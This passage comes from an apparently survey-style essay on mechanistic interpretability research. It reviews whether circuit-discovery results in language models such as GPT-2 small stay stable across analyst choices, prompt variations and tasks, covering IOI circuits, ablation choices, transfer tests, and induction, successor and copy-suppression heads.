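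This program is fully determinate, and its two circuits differ because working out the position is part of the task for one and taken as given for the other. Similarly, a circuit found with zero ablation on IOI must include whatever makes GPT-2 small predict a name at all, while one found with mean ablation need only include what makes it pick the right name. Changing the ablation can therefore change the question the analyst is asking.

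### 15,840 ways to look for the IOI circuit

Mahale tested a much wider range of choices in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using IOI in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two analysts using circuits would file the same account. Mahale varied seven kinds of choice, drew every option from a published implementation, and fixed the analysis plan before running the main search.

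| Choice | Options planned | Disagreement with this choice held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Score used to evaluate the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Contrasting prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Discovery seed | 5 | 73.1% |

One of the search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings ("specifications"). In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit. A fixed piece of code turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

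Mahale measured disagreement as the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, yield different claims:

disagreement = 1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of specifications and *n*ᵢ is the number that yield claim *i*. Suppose five analysts study a network, and three say "early layers" while two say "late layers". The sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and *N*(*N* − 1) is 5 × 4 = 20, so the disagreement is 1 − 8/20, or 60 per cent. Counting pairs gives the same result, because six of the ten possible pairs of analysts disagree.

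Disagreement across the 7,561 real specifications was 73.2 per cent. All nine possible claims occurred, and disagreement would have been about 89 per cent if they had been equally common. The most common claim, that the circuit was distributed and mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1 per cent of the specifications. The second most common, that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5 per cent. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 per cent.

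Much of this variation comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one overlaps with it by only 0.1 per cent, so some very low overlaps were inevitable. Size also affects the claims. All 2,067 specifications that produced 10,000-edge circuits led to the same claim, which by elimination must be "early and distributed", and they make up two thirds of the specifications supporting it. A circuit of that size contains nearly a third of GPT-2 small's edges, so calling it "early" explains little about how the network does IOI. Another 2,492 specifications produced circuits of just 10 edges, and circuits of that size got only about 51 per cent of the prompts right, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. The two most common claims contradict each other, as Mahale points out, but in many cases the conflict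 is between a circuit that includes a large part of the network and one that can't do the task.

When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only claims about layers, disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent. This figure is fairer for a dispute about where the network does IOI, but it may understate the disagreement because it includes the very large circuits, which always agreed. Among circuits of 10 to 2,000 edges, pairs of the same size disagreed on the fuller claim, which includes size, between 34 and 58 per cent of the time.

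The searches did find something about the network, since with circuit size held fixed, the circuits they found disagreed on the fuller claim in 27.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 42.3 per cent for randomly chosen circuits. Without controlling for size, the comparison is misleading because large random circuits touch every component and always yield the same claim.

The circuits may differ in structure but behave alike. Mahale found that two circuits succeeded on the same prompts hardly more often than expected from their separate accuracies, and concluded that they were not interchangeable. This is unsurprising for the smallest circuits, which were close to guessing. The largest were right about 95 per cent of the time, so the result mainly means that their few mistakes fell on different prompts, which could also happen with two noisy copies of the same mechanism.

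The 7,561 claims are also an uneven sample. Only 0.3 per cent of specifications failed to produce a circuit when they used comprehensiveness, a score that measures how much performance suffers when the circuit is removed from the network. The failure rate was 77.9 per cent for specifications that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52 per cent of the claims instead of the planned quarter. Mahale studied one model and one task, and has planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m.

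Some of the seven choices are part of the task description rather than the method. The choice of contrasting prompts is one example, though fixing it made little difference. Fixing the score reduced disagreement the most, but only to 59.4 per cent, so differences between scores explain only part of it. The choice of score also affects which question is being answered, because different scores can measure different things, and the parts a network needs may not be the parts that are sufficient.

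### How small differences become large ones

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a later paper by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, helps explain why settings matter so much. It treats circuit search as a sampling problem. Each edge has an average effect over all the prompts that count as the task. The researcher estimates that average from a sample of prompts and keeps the edges with the highest estimates.

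Méloux, Portet and Peyrard first measured exact effects by patching every edge of GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, which estimates these effects more quickly, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The average can still be estimated despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean. But each edge is either kept or dropped, so even a small error can change the outcome for many edges whose scores lie close to the cutoff. The mean overlap of 0.561 reported earlier is well below 0.8, the minimum the researchers tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

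Changing the method had larger effects. In the Greater-Than task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completes a date range with a later year. One version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges for this task. Changing how it combined scores across prompts and what it patched in produced a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were among the 28. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts, so faithfulness gave no reason to prefer either. In a similar comparison on IOI, the circuits shared only one edge, but they differed from the full model on about 70 per cent of prompts or more, so neither explains much.

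Méloux, Portet and Peyrard distinguish instability from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data could not single out one circuit, and they do not conclude that there is no right circuit. Non-identifiability would produce instability, but sampling noise and rough estimates also produce it, and researchers can reduce both. Overlap also gives every edge equal weight, so it could be low even when a few important edges stay in the circuit while many minor ones change.

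### Procedures that give steadier circuits

If edges near the cutoff cause much of the trouble, one remedy is to leave them out. *Certified Circuits* does this for any search method. For image classification, it starts with 50 pictures of one class, such as crocodiles. It drops each picture with 60 per cent probability, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a neuron only if, with high confidence, more than 95 per cent of such searches would include it. It abstains on neurons that the searches include only some of the time.

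The procedure comes with a guarantee. If *p* is the probability of dropping a picture and τ is the required level of agreement, then someone can add, remove or replace up to *r* pictures without changing any decision on which the procedure did not abstain, where

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, *r* is 1. Larger collections of pictures allow stronger guarantees, because the procedure can drop more of them each time and still leave enough for the search.

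The mean overlap of 0.973 reported earlier averages over 100 image classes. The discovery seeds changed only which pictures the procedure dropped, while the set of pictures and the underlying search method stayed the same. The procedure also leaves out whatever varies, so high overlap is close to automatic, and the paper itself calls the circuits "stable by construction".

Ordinary searches can also be stable. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle studied how four language models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm". They ran EAP-IG on three different samples of prompts for each model, and the overlap between circuits ranged from 0.8 to 1.0, well above the 0.561 that Méloux,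 Portet and Peyrard found with the same family of methods. One possible reason is that Punzo and colleagues used 500 prompts per search and only chose prompts where the model had a clear, correct preference.

They also have some evidence that the search found edges that matter. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, while ablating other sets of 20 did not reduce it by a comparable amount. Even so, they call the circuits "task-relative causal subgraphs", because another contrast or type of ablation might pick out different edges.

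A third result suggests that connections may be the wrong level at which to look for stability. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for changing a language model's behaviour, for example to make it less toxic. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. The method connects features in different layers if they are active together and point in similar directions, and keeps the connections that are more common on toxic prompts than on harmless ones. It then averages the directions of the selected features in each layer to get a steering direction, which it adds to the model's internal state.

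Redrawing the prompts with two seeds in Gemma-2-2B gave circuits whose connections overlapped by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The steering directions hardly changed, with cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy, where 1 means the same direction. The effects on behaviour were also nearly the same.

One interpretation is that the model really has a direction for toxicity, and that each search reaches it through a different sample of features. Saadatinia and colleagues give a more modest explanation, that an average depends little on exactly which features go into it. The stability also depends on the contrasting prompts. When the researchers kept the sycophancy prompts but redrew the contrasting ones from the same source, the similarity of the steering directions fell to 0.45. When they used unrelated web text as the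 contrast, steering had no effect on sycophancy.

Successful steering is weak evidence about how a model is divided into parts. In steering tests on toxicity in Gemma, replacing the trained autoencoder with a random one lowered the effect only from 0.075 to 0.062, although the random one failed the other tests. Finding a stable direction for toxicity also does not show which steps the model takes or which component carries out each step.

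### Reliability and validity

A circuit search can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy every morning: it can give the same wrong result each time. If a program always returned the first 100 edges in a list, its results would overlap perfectly from run to run, but nobody would think it had found natural parts. To show that a stable method has found them, researchers need evidence that does not come from repeating the method.

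*Certified Circuits* offers accuracy on new images as evidence of this kind. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary circuits. But the full network was right only 7 per cent of the time, so neither kind of circuit was reproducing its behaviour. The test also scored each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" every time would score 100 per cent.

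Pictures of what the neurons respond to raise a similar problem. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons on which the procedure abstained respond to hands and wrists. The paper treats hands and wrists as spurious cues. But if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, a circuit that leaves them out describes what a watch is better than it describes how the network recognises one.

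Results in the same paper suggest that certified circuits depend on how neurons are scored. The researchers used three scoring methods, and the most accurate certified circuits kept on average 34, 50 and 59 per cent of the neurons. Even if the smallest circuit lay entirely inside the largest, the two would overlap by only about 57 per cent. The researchers chose each size separately to maximise accuracy, so circuits of equal size might agree better. However, the guarantee covers only changes to the pictures, so it does not ensure that another scoring method would select the same neurons.

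A stronger test of validity uses models whose mechanism researchers already know. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* includes ten such models, built to contain specified circuits. In one of them, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered versions of the same size. The altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness, measured by zero ablation, in 72 per cent of comparisons. In those cases, it matched the model's answers on new prompts an average of 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit did. Repeating the test on the same prompts would give the same wrong ranking.

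Their explanation is that ablation puts a circuit in unnatural surroundings, and some circuits happen to work better there than others. To test this, they took 100 cases in which the worse circuit had scored higher on faithfulness, and restored some of the network's normal values outside the two circuits. In 96 of these cases, the better circuit then scored higher, although neither circuit had changed.

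Using several scores is only a partial safeguard. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits that search methods had found in pretrained language models, the worse circuit did better on all three scores used. The scores measure the output differently, but each comparison used the same ablation for all three, so they shared that ablation's bias. Geng and colleagues' own standard for which circuit is worse has a similar limitation, because it measures how often a circuit gives the full model's answer while patching replaces everything outside the circuit.

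A method that recovers the mechanism people designed into a built model may do much worse on a mechanism that a network learned in training. With patching, the standard faithfulness score ranked the worse of two EAP-IG circuits above the better one in 2.5 per cent of pairs in the built models, but in 24.4 per cent of pairs in pretrained language models. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ.

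## Whether the circuit stays the same when the inputs change

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts, which assumes the network handles them all the same way. To a person, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" pose the same problem, because the next verb has to agree with its subject in both. A network may use one procedure for both or a different one for each. To find out which, researchers keep the network and the search method fixed and change only the prompts.

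### Different sentence patterns

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher first tried to reduce the noise in the search itself. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's total change by its average gradient over *n* small steps from the contrasting prompt to the original one. Their alternative, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

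EAP-IG score = (*a*ₙ − *a*₀) × (*g*₀ + … + *g*ₙ₋₁) / *n*

CEAP score = *g*₀(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + … + *g*ₙ₋₁(*a*ₙ − *a*ₙ₋₁)

Here *a* is the edge's value and *g* is the gradient. In a case that Wu and colleagues constructed, the value rises in three steps of 1/3, 1, and 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0, and 1. The real effect on the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9, so it ranks this edge above another that has a larger real effect, 1.

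Across several samples of 1,000 prompts with the same sentence pattern, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. This consistency did not extend to prompts with different patterns. When the researchers used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to their pattern. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. Search noise is unlikely to explain this, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

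One possible reason is the position of the noun that determines the verb. In "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, so the information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the prompt about the senators, the noun comes much earlier, so attention heads have to move the information to that position. If this is what separates the groups, "subject-verb agreement" refers to two rather different tasks for the network.

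Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the sentence pattern in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is less certain, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the network, fell short of the researchers' target for faithfulness.

They swapped circuits between prompts only once, using the two prompts above. They measured the probability of verbs in the right form minus the probability of verbs in the wrong form.

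| | Senators prompt | Teachers prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Circuit found on the same prompt | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Circuit found on the other prompt | 0.26 | −0.22 |

The teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt, but the senators circuit failed on the teachers prompt. Wu and colleagues say the senators circuit pushed the model in the opposite of the intended direction. But everything outside the circuit carried values from a contrasting prompt that calls for the other verb form, so a circuit that did nothing could also have produced a negative score. Distinguishing these two explanations requires the score with no circuit in place.

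Faithfulness scores for single prompts can also mislead. As Wu and colleagues enlarged the circuit for one prompt, its score went from nearly right to wrong by a factor of about 80. They attribute such extremes to the way the score is calculated, which divides the circuit's response by the full network's. If the network's preference changes by 0.01 between the contrasting and original prompts and the circuit's changes by 0.21, the circuit scores 21 instead of the ideal 1, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. The same difference would barely affect the score on a prompt where the network responds strongly.

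Perhaps a network with fewer connections would have to use one circuit for every pattern. Wu and colleagues tested this on coding models that Gao and colleagues had trained to have very few nonzero parameters. In one task, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. Circuits for different code patterns had an average overlap of 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse model of similar ability. In a second task, both figures were 0.39. Random circuits of this size would overlap by less than 0.03, so the patterns share much of their circuitry, but sparsity did not increase the overlap. Among the sparse models, those with the fewest parameters showed more overlap between patterns, but they also showed more overlap between tasks, so the same parts may simply have been used for more purposes.

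### Name order and wording in IOI

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked for similar groups among IOI prompts. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for a single prompt. It starts with a head that attends to a particular token and splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, each along one direction. It then removes the most important contributions until the head no longer attends to that token. The removed contributions are the head's "signals", and the method traces their sources in the same way.

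The researchers used 15 wordings, each with the two names in both orders. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed smaller groups that followed the wording. A way of dividing IOI prompts that is sensible for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

The two groups in GPT-2 small use many of the same components. Head 9.9, one of the Name Movers, appears in both but receives very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, the labels describe vaguer structural cues. Franco and colleagues conclude that the head gets its information from a different mechanism in each case, but caution that the labels are suggestive rather than conclusive.

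At least part of this result has a simpler interpretation. The signals that reach head 9.9 in the two groups point in roughly opposite directions. A single mechanism could produce this pattern by recording whether the repeated name came first or second, since the record would take a different value for each name order. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on mainly this kind of positional information.

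Franco and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared parts and different signals in mGPT, a multilingual model. It used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but its IOI circuits fell into groups first by name order and then by language.

The size of the parts also affects how stable a circuit looks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the highest-scoring 10 per cent of parts. They then measured the share of each circuit made up of parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts. The median share was 88.6 per cent when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons. A circuit can therefore look mostly fixed at one scale and mostly different for each prompt at another. The high figure may partly reflect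 components that matter for almost any task.

### Rare and common words in a copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words in a prompt were, which should make no difference to the task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands based on how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

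Most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with frequency. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only about 27 per cent of the edges found in a round of searches appeared in all five conditions, which made the circuits look specialised. But two circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from different bands. This gap was statistically reliable in all five models but never larger than 0.032.

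To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers ran transfer tests, in which a circuit found under one condition has to do the task under another. They began with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges they classed as specific to one band, and compared the gain on that band with the gain on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition

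In the largest model, the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 percentage points, so the efficiency was 97 per cent. It was above 92 per cent in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task and had an efficiency of 81 per cent. Adding the same number of random edges improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

The added edges may be less specific to one band than the description suggests. In every model, adding them raises accuracy on the circuit's own band by the full difference between the common edges and the complete circuit. The test therefore seems to have added every edge in the circuit outside the common set, including edges that several bands share. If so, the test shows that complete circuits transfer well between bands, which is still evidence against a separate mechanism for each band.

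The common edges alone recovered 71 per cent of the complete circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. The larger set of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

Circuit size may explain the one result that looks like specialisation. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words got 92.1 per cent of prompts with more common words right, but circuits found on more common words got only 71.7 per cent right on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. A second experiment supports this explanation, because in a task where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

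Three repeated searches within one band found circuits in the largest model that shared only 21 to 27 per cent of their edges, yet each circuit did about as well on the other samples' test prompts as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that ACDC samples from an equivalence class of circuits, a set of subgraphs with different edges that do the same job. Each search returns one member of the set, and small differences in the prompts can determine which one.

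They add that the two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts. This is weak support, because circuits with 88 to 96 per cent accuracy would agree in this way on about 79 to 92 per cent of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated, as Mahale found for IOI circuits from different settings.

### Swapping internal values between bands

The researchers also tested the models without using the circuits. They took the model's internal state at the end of a prompt from one band and put it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

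This shows that the models represent the result in the same way for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence about how they compute it. The researchers report the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in every model, at layer 23 of 24 in one case. By then the state may already contain the answer, and two different procedures could produce it in the same form. Swaps in the first few layers never changed the output to the other prompt's target.

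One real difference in processing was that the models reached their final answer later for rare words, typically 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the layers, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common words. The circuits showed the same delay. So word frequency affects when the answer emerges, even if the same mechanism produces it.

### A test with two known mechanisms

A transfer test is useful only if it can detect differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where it should find one. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, each signalled by a cue. After one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word that followed it. After the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and give a memorised answer.

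In six of the seven models that learned both rules, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not memory, and disabling the MLP blocks did the reverse. These six therefore had separate mechanisms. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and a transfer efficiency of about −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

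The same procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they rely on different kinds of components. It might miss subtler differences, such as when two mechanisms use the same heads in different ways.

How strictly researchers test a circuit also matters. Many earlier studies kept every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including connections that the search had rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions this way, accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. This made the common edges look almost complete and hid the task's need for further edges, which a search can choose in many ways.

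### What transfer between sentence patterns can show

The studies of sentence patterns and word frequency have different results, but they do not contradict each other, because a new sentence pattern can move the relevant word, while a rarer noun leaves it in place. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on subject-verb agreement, the task that Wu and colleagues had used, keeping one sentence pattern throughout and changing only how common the nouns were. Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one band, and transfer efficiency was between 94 and 99 per cent.

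Researchers cannot determine from overlap alone whether two circuits are different mechanisms or interchangeable samples of one. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits shared very few edges, yet both did the task. The sharp division that Wu and colleagues found is better evidence of different mechanisms than the small gaps between frequency bands, but exchanging the circuits is the most direct check.

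Rai, Geva and Yao did this on a larger scale in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the difficulty, syntax or subject matter, and tested 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. Those 7 included IOI pairs in all three models.

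| Study | What changed in the prompts | Transfer tests | Swaps between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence or code pattern | One pair of prompts | No |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording, language | No | No |
| Rai and colleagues | Difficulty, syntax, subject matter | 136 pairs of variants | No |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Between all conditions | Yes |

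Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed whenever the loss was larger than sampling noise could explain, so some of their failures may be small. Bayat Makou and colleagues also detected a reliable advantage of about 2 or 3 percentage points for a circuit's own band, but treated it as minor. The two papers therefore disagree partly about how much loss should count as a failure.

Some of the losses were large. In one task, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then has to say what a particular box contains. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overlap was a poor predictor of such failures. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, though it fell to 0.45 for pairs that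 transferred neither way.

A circuit can fail to transfer because the variant changed the task, rather than because the network has two procedures for one task. In one of the IOI variants that Rai and colleagues wrote, Mary is mentioned a second time, talking on the phone, before John gives away the drink. A person would still call this IOI, but both names now occur twice, so the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed, which removes any repeated name, leaves no answer.

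Successful transfer can also mislead, because a circuit can work on two kinds of prompt by containing two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran one search on an equal mixture of addition problems and box questions in Llama. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as the circuits found for each task alone. Those separate circuits failed on each other's task, scoring −0.17 and 0.12, and nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in one or both of them. The presence of two mechanisms is also one possible explanation for transfer in only one direction.

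A good test for the two groups of agreement prompts in GPT-2 small would be to swap circuits of several sizes between the groups, and compare the results with those from swapping circuits within each group. If the circuits worked equally well in both cases, their low overlap would reflect different connections that can do the same job. If they worked only within their own group, two mechanisms would be the better explanation.

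This would not settle the question about head 9.9, because the same edges can carry different signals. Researchers would have to replace the signal the head receives under one name order with the signal it receives under the other. If one mechanism records which name was repeated, the swap should make the head attend to the wrong name. If the signals come from unrelated mechanisms, there is no reason to expect such a clean reversal.

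### Letting the network define the task

In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, 15 sentence patterns produced only two main groups of circuits. They argue that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task because it can take countless forms, but the number of forms alone does not show this, since new patterns might mostly fall into the same groups. Researchers would still need to test new patterns, because a circuit found on one set of patterns gives little assurance about the rest.

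They suggest instead defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. The boundary of a task would then depend on the network's organisation, which is what a natural division requires. But deciding when two circuits are the same is difficult. If researchers decide by overlap, they may split one mechanism into many tasks, because interchangeable circuits can share few edges. If they decide by transfer, they may merge two mechanisms that happen to fit into one large circuit.

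Rai and colleagues tried a version of this idea by grouping prompts according to which edges scored highly on each one, then searching for a circuit for each group. Without using variant labels, the method largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where transfer had failed in both directions. In the other pairs, its circuits did not consistently separate the prompts better than circuits from random groups did. For these comparisons within a task, the researchers specified the number of groups.

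## Whether the same parts serve different tasks

Wang and colleagues called a head a Name Mover because of what it did on IOI prompts. The label would be more informative about GPT-2 small if it also predicted what the head does on a task they hadn't used to find it, such as copying a colour from a list. Such a label would be projectible in Goodman's sense. Its success would also be hard to attribute to the original prompts, contrast or output measure, because the new task has its own. Reuse is therefore strong evidence for a natural subtask, unless the two tasks share parts for some less interesting reason.

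### Induction heads

The leading candidate for a reusable subtask is induction, which exploits the fact that text repeats itself. If a passage has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", then "Dursley" is a good guess the next time "Mrs" appears. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers make this guess together:

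1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before.
2. When the model reaches "Mrs" again, the later head, called the induction head, searches for a position that records "Mrs" as the previous token, and attends to it.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

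Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit. A random sequence has no grammar or meaning, so the label depends very little on any particular language task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites induction heads as an example of what Shea calls non-content-specific computation, in which the procedure is the same whatever the content.

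The researchers also tested such heads on other text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose translation should come next. Another worked on made-up lists in which, for example, a month paired with an animal was labelled 0 and a colour paired with a fruit was labelled 3. It placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The researchers call these examples anecdotal.

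It is unclear whether copying and translating are the same subtask. Literal copying could be a special case of finding something similar and continuing in the same way. Or a head might copy when it reads tokens directly and do something more abstract when it reads the output of earlier layers. The translation head fits the attention part of the definition much better than the copying part, since it scored 0.85 for attending to the right place on random text but only 0.20 for copying.

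Later evidence suggests at least two subtasks. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words. Models need the token heads to repeat nonsense and the word heads to translate. When the researchers ablated the token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

Token copying may have more than one mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some heads in GPT-2 first find the earlier "Mrs", then retrieve its position and move one place forward. This gives the same result as the procedure above, so "induction" could name a task that different mechanisms perform.

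### How much induction explains

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability of a language model to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the text. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Their evidence was strong for small models without MLP blocks, where removing the heads removed almost all of the improvement. For large models, they acknowledged that their evidence was mainly correlational.

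Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean picking up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both abilities in 12 models, comparing induction heads with function-vector heads. The average output of function-vector heads over prompts for a task helps the model do that task even when the examples in the prompt have scrambled answers.

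Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks taught by example, but some of these heads also ranked highly as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

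Olsson and colleagues' measure gave the opposite result in models with more than 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared three models and found a similar division. Function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples in all three, while the effect of removing induction heads grew with the length of the preceding text.

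These results are evidence against the claim that induction heads are the main cause of every ability that uses context. They don't undermine the label itself, since a head can perform induction reliably without having such a broad role. Induction heads and function-vector heads also overlap more than the ablations suggest. Function-vector heads typically scored higher for induction than 90 to 95 per cent of heads, and many had started as induction heads earlier in training. Because the experiment left function-vector heads intact, it may not have ablated the induction heads that contributed most.

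Induction heads also rely on other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that induction heads became worse at learning patterns when the researchers disabled heads that match the current context to earlier ones. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm.

### Successor heads and copy suppression

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for such heads by passing single tokens through a model's first MLP block and then through one head's weights. They counted a head as a successor head if it favoured the next item over every other item in the sequence for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters.

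They also found a possible reason why one head can handle several sequences. Pythia-1.4B represents "2", "32" and "February" partly with a shared feature for items whose position in their sequence ends in 2. A probe trained to read the last digit of ordinary numbers gave the right answer for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. This explanation is incomplete, because editing these features changed the head's output as expected for many numbers and months but not for days or letters.

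On ordinary text, the label "successor head" described less of what the head did. Gould and colleagues sampled passages from Pythia's training data and looked at where the successor head in Pythia-1.4B improved the model's predictions. Succession accounted for 38 per cent of the improvement. About a third came from three other roles: completing acronyms, copying earlier tokens, and favouring later items in a sequence without singling out the next one. The remaining 29 per cent fitted none of these descriptions.

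The preference for later items may belong to the same subtask as succession, since the head's weights favour all later items over earlier ones. Acronyms are harder to explain this way. After "Medical Research Council Technology (", the head helps the model write "MR", which has no obvious connection to counting. A researcher who tested only days and numbers would have labelled the head correctly but known little about what else it does.

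*Copy Suppression* takes the opposite approach and starts from ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit. They describe its main role in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
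3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

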